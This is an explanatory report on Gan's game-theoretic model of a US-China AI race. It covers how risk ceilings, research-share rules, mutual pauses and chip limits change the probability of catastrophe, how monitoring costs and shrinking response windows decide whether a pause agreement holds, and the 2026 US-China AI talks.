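Gan adds a follower to the 18-month scenario from the earlier paper on risk ceilings. The follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted. Both numbers are assumptions from the AI Futures Project. The model matches them only if the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, a share nobody has measured.

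In this scenario, some rules that make the leader's development safer also make the world more dangerous. Without the follower, a monthly risk ceiling would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and a rule that only older models may do AI research would lower it to 68%. The table shows what happens when the follower keeps racing.

| Rule in the leading country | Global probability of catastrophe | Part caused by the follower | Global probability if both countries finish |
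|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47 points | 99% |
| Older models only for AI research | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
| Minimum shares that leave 5% for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10 points | 94% |

The ceiling and the model lag slow the leader late, when its models are most dangerous. The follower then almost catches up, and for some months two countries operate extremely dangerous systems, one of them with weaker safety research. Minimum shares spread the delay over the whole period. The AI Futures Project counted this as a flaw, but delaying the leader late is less worthwhile when a rival uses the time to catch up.

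Minimum shares also do well because they increase safety research. If a leader cut its research to 2.5% of its compute without adding safety work, the global probability would be 57%. Raising the safety share to 25% at full speed gives the same probability.

The ranking of the rules depends on what happens after one country builds AI that surpasses all human experts. In the second column of the table, that country then ends the danger from both countries' AI, for example by defending everyone against the other's systems. In the last column, the other country continues until it has built such AI too. Neither the ceiling nor the lag is then worse than an unrestricted race, but the risk is very high under every rule, because the leader's restraint does little to reduce the danger from the follower's models.

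A leader that slows down can also stay ahead but remain vulnerable to surprises. In Gan's model, a leader that devotes 0.85% of its compute to capability research just avoids being overtaken before it finishes. But the follower ends up so close that the leader would have practically no time to react to anything unexpected.

### Why a mutual pause becomes harder to keep

If both countries pause, neither loses ground to the other. In this scenario, the leader can pause alone for at most 12 months before the follower overtakes it. A mutual pause of 24 months, with safety research on both sides, lowers the global probability of catastrophe to 7%, but the probability is still 79% if both countries later run to completion.

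Each country would be tempted to cheat. According to Gan, the time the leader has to respond to a secret advance equals the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any time the leader needs to restart.

The time the follower would need to catch up shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply. Their models stay the same, but they keep getting new chips, so a secret program that starts in the second year has more compute than one that starts on the first day. If compute doubles every six months and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors would miss this change if they compared only the two countries' models.

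Gan uses a simple game to derive two conditions on which the agreement's survival depends. Each country receives a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other advances. A country that discovers cheating therefore restarts its own program, because racing is better for it than waiting. Gan chose these payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration.

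The deterrence condition is that cheating must not pay on average. If monitoring catches a cheat in time with probability q, cheating is worth

q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2

This is no more than the 2.5 from complying if q is at least 32%. A shorter window gives inspectors less time to reach that 32%, so they have to inspect more intensively and monitoring costs more.

Each country will join only if it prefers the agreement, after paying for monitoring, to an open race. The agreement is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs and an open race is worth 1.0, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

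| Months into the pause | Leader's time to respond | Cost of enough monitoring | Would both countries pay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window is 6.9 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would lose more from the agreement than it would gain from avoiding the race.

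Deterrence in this sense is weak protection, because a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, the countries would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring at the start of the pause, more than three times what either would accept.

### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

| Change to Gan's example | Both countries can support the agreement until |
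|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Growing compute shortens the follower's time to respond as well | Month 12.4 |
| The agreement commits both countries to equal safety research | Month 25.5 |
| The follower's own research is about twice as fast | Month 8.0 |

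The last row may describe China better than the main example does. In the main example, the follower does only as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. In the last row the figure is about 7%, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of one sixteenth. A follower that relies less on copying slows down less as it approaches the leader, so the follower in the last row catches up in 9.1 months instead of 12.

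Gan's example also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive defeat. Yet a leader that noticed nothing and restarted on schedule after 36 months would still build the strongest AI first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. A follower would gain from cheating only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, for example for cyberattacks.

The payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, half the scenario's figure. At the scenario's 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart a race that would probably kill everyone. The follower knows this, so at first no amount of monitoring deters it from breaking the agreement. As safety research makes a race more survivable, the leader's threat to restart becomes believable after about six months. The agreement then holds only until month 10.4. If the scenario's risk is much lower, at 25% for a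 single country at full speed, the agreement barely lasts through its first days because the countries have less to gain from it.

Negotiators therefore can't use the example to predict how long a treaty would last. It shows more reliably that a secret breakout gets faster as compute grows, so a detection standard that is fast enough in the treaty's first year may be too slow by the third.

### A five-year pause and the supply of chips

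In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario for an international agreement to limit AI. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts and restart it in 2040. Both countries declare their compute and open their research to inspection. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

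If the pause in Gan's example lasted five years and nothing else changed, the window would shrink to about one month by the end. Both countries would keep paying for monitoring that long only if it cost roughly a sixth of what Gan assumes. At half the assumed cost, the agreement would last about three years. These figures are only a rough guide, because Plan A pauses at a higher level of capability than Gan's example.

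In *AI 2040*, the international agreement comes first, but the AI Futures Project now thinks it may be better to start with American rules and extend them abroad later. The United States could adjust the project's suggested risk ceiling in response to China's conduct, matching Chinese restraint and relaxing the ceiling if China sped up.

In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because compute grows. If chip production were limited to replacing retired chips, a 12-month window would stay at 12 months. Slower growth would also prolong the agreement. If the window starts at 12 months, a rough calculation with Gan's equation suggests that the agreement would last about 25 months if compute grew 2.6-fold a year, as it has recently, and about four years if it grew 1.58-fold a year. A production limit would also leave a smaller overhang if the agreement collapsed.

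Under a limit on compute, the time each country has to respond to a rival's breakout would still shrink, but more slowly, because people could still find more efficient training methods. This is why the MIRI draft agreement restricts research as well as chips. The limit would also have to cover both the United States and China, since each country's time to respond depends on how much compute the other has. American export controls slow only Chinese growth, so they give the United States more time but leave China as exposed as before to an American breakout. China would have little reason to accept a pause on those terms.

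Without a rival's consent, a leader may gain more time by better protecting its models and methods, which would slow their diffusion, than by controlling chips. In Gan's scenario, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months.

### Arms control and the Montreal Protocol

Rivals have reached verified agreements before. In 1989, American officials preparing for the START treaty on nuclear missiles divided verification into collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan's response window applies the same reasoning to AI. Because each side had thousands of warheads, a few hidden missiles changed little and inspectors could work slowly, but one hidden AI program might matter much more.

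Arms control is nevertheless rare. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is because inspections that prove compliance can also expose military secrets. Inspectors in an AI data centre might learn how the other country trains its models. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, so the full burden may be higher.

A limit on chip production would resemble, in some ways, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which nearly every country phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The protocol controlled production and restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, which gave them a reason to join. Like those chemicals, AI chips come from few factories. But industry found substitutes for most of the chemicals, and AI chips have no comparable substitute. Cheating would also be more tempting, because it might bring a country military superiority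 rather than a little money.

### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China had held a first dialogue on AI by 24 September 2026, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). They then agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical, but the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

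Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This was not in any written statement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). During the same trip he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

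These understandings don't limit compute or capability, and they don't provide for chip declarations or data centre inspections. An incident channel could still be useful later, because a country that discovers a suspicious training run needs a quick way to ask about it before restarting its own program. Shared testing methods would help the two governments agree on what counts as a dangerous model.

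The dispute over chips works against an agreement. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* predicts more tension before a trade truce deadline in January. Bessent argues that keeping the technological lead is America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models. As long as that is American policy, China has reason to suspect that a proposal to freeze chip production is meant to make the lead permanent.
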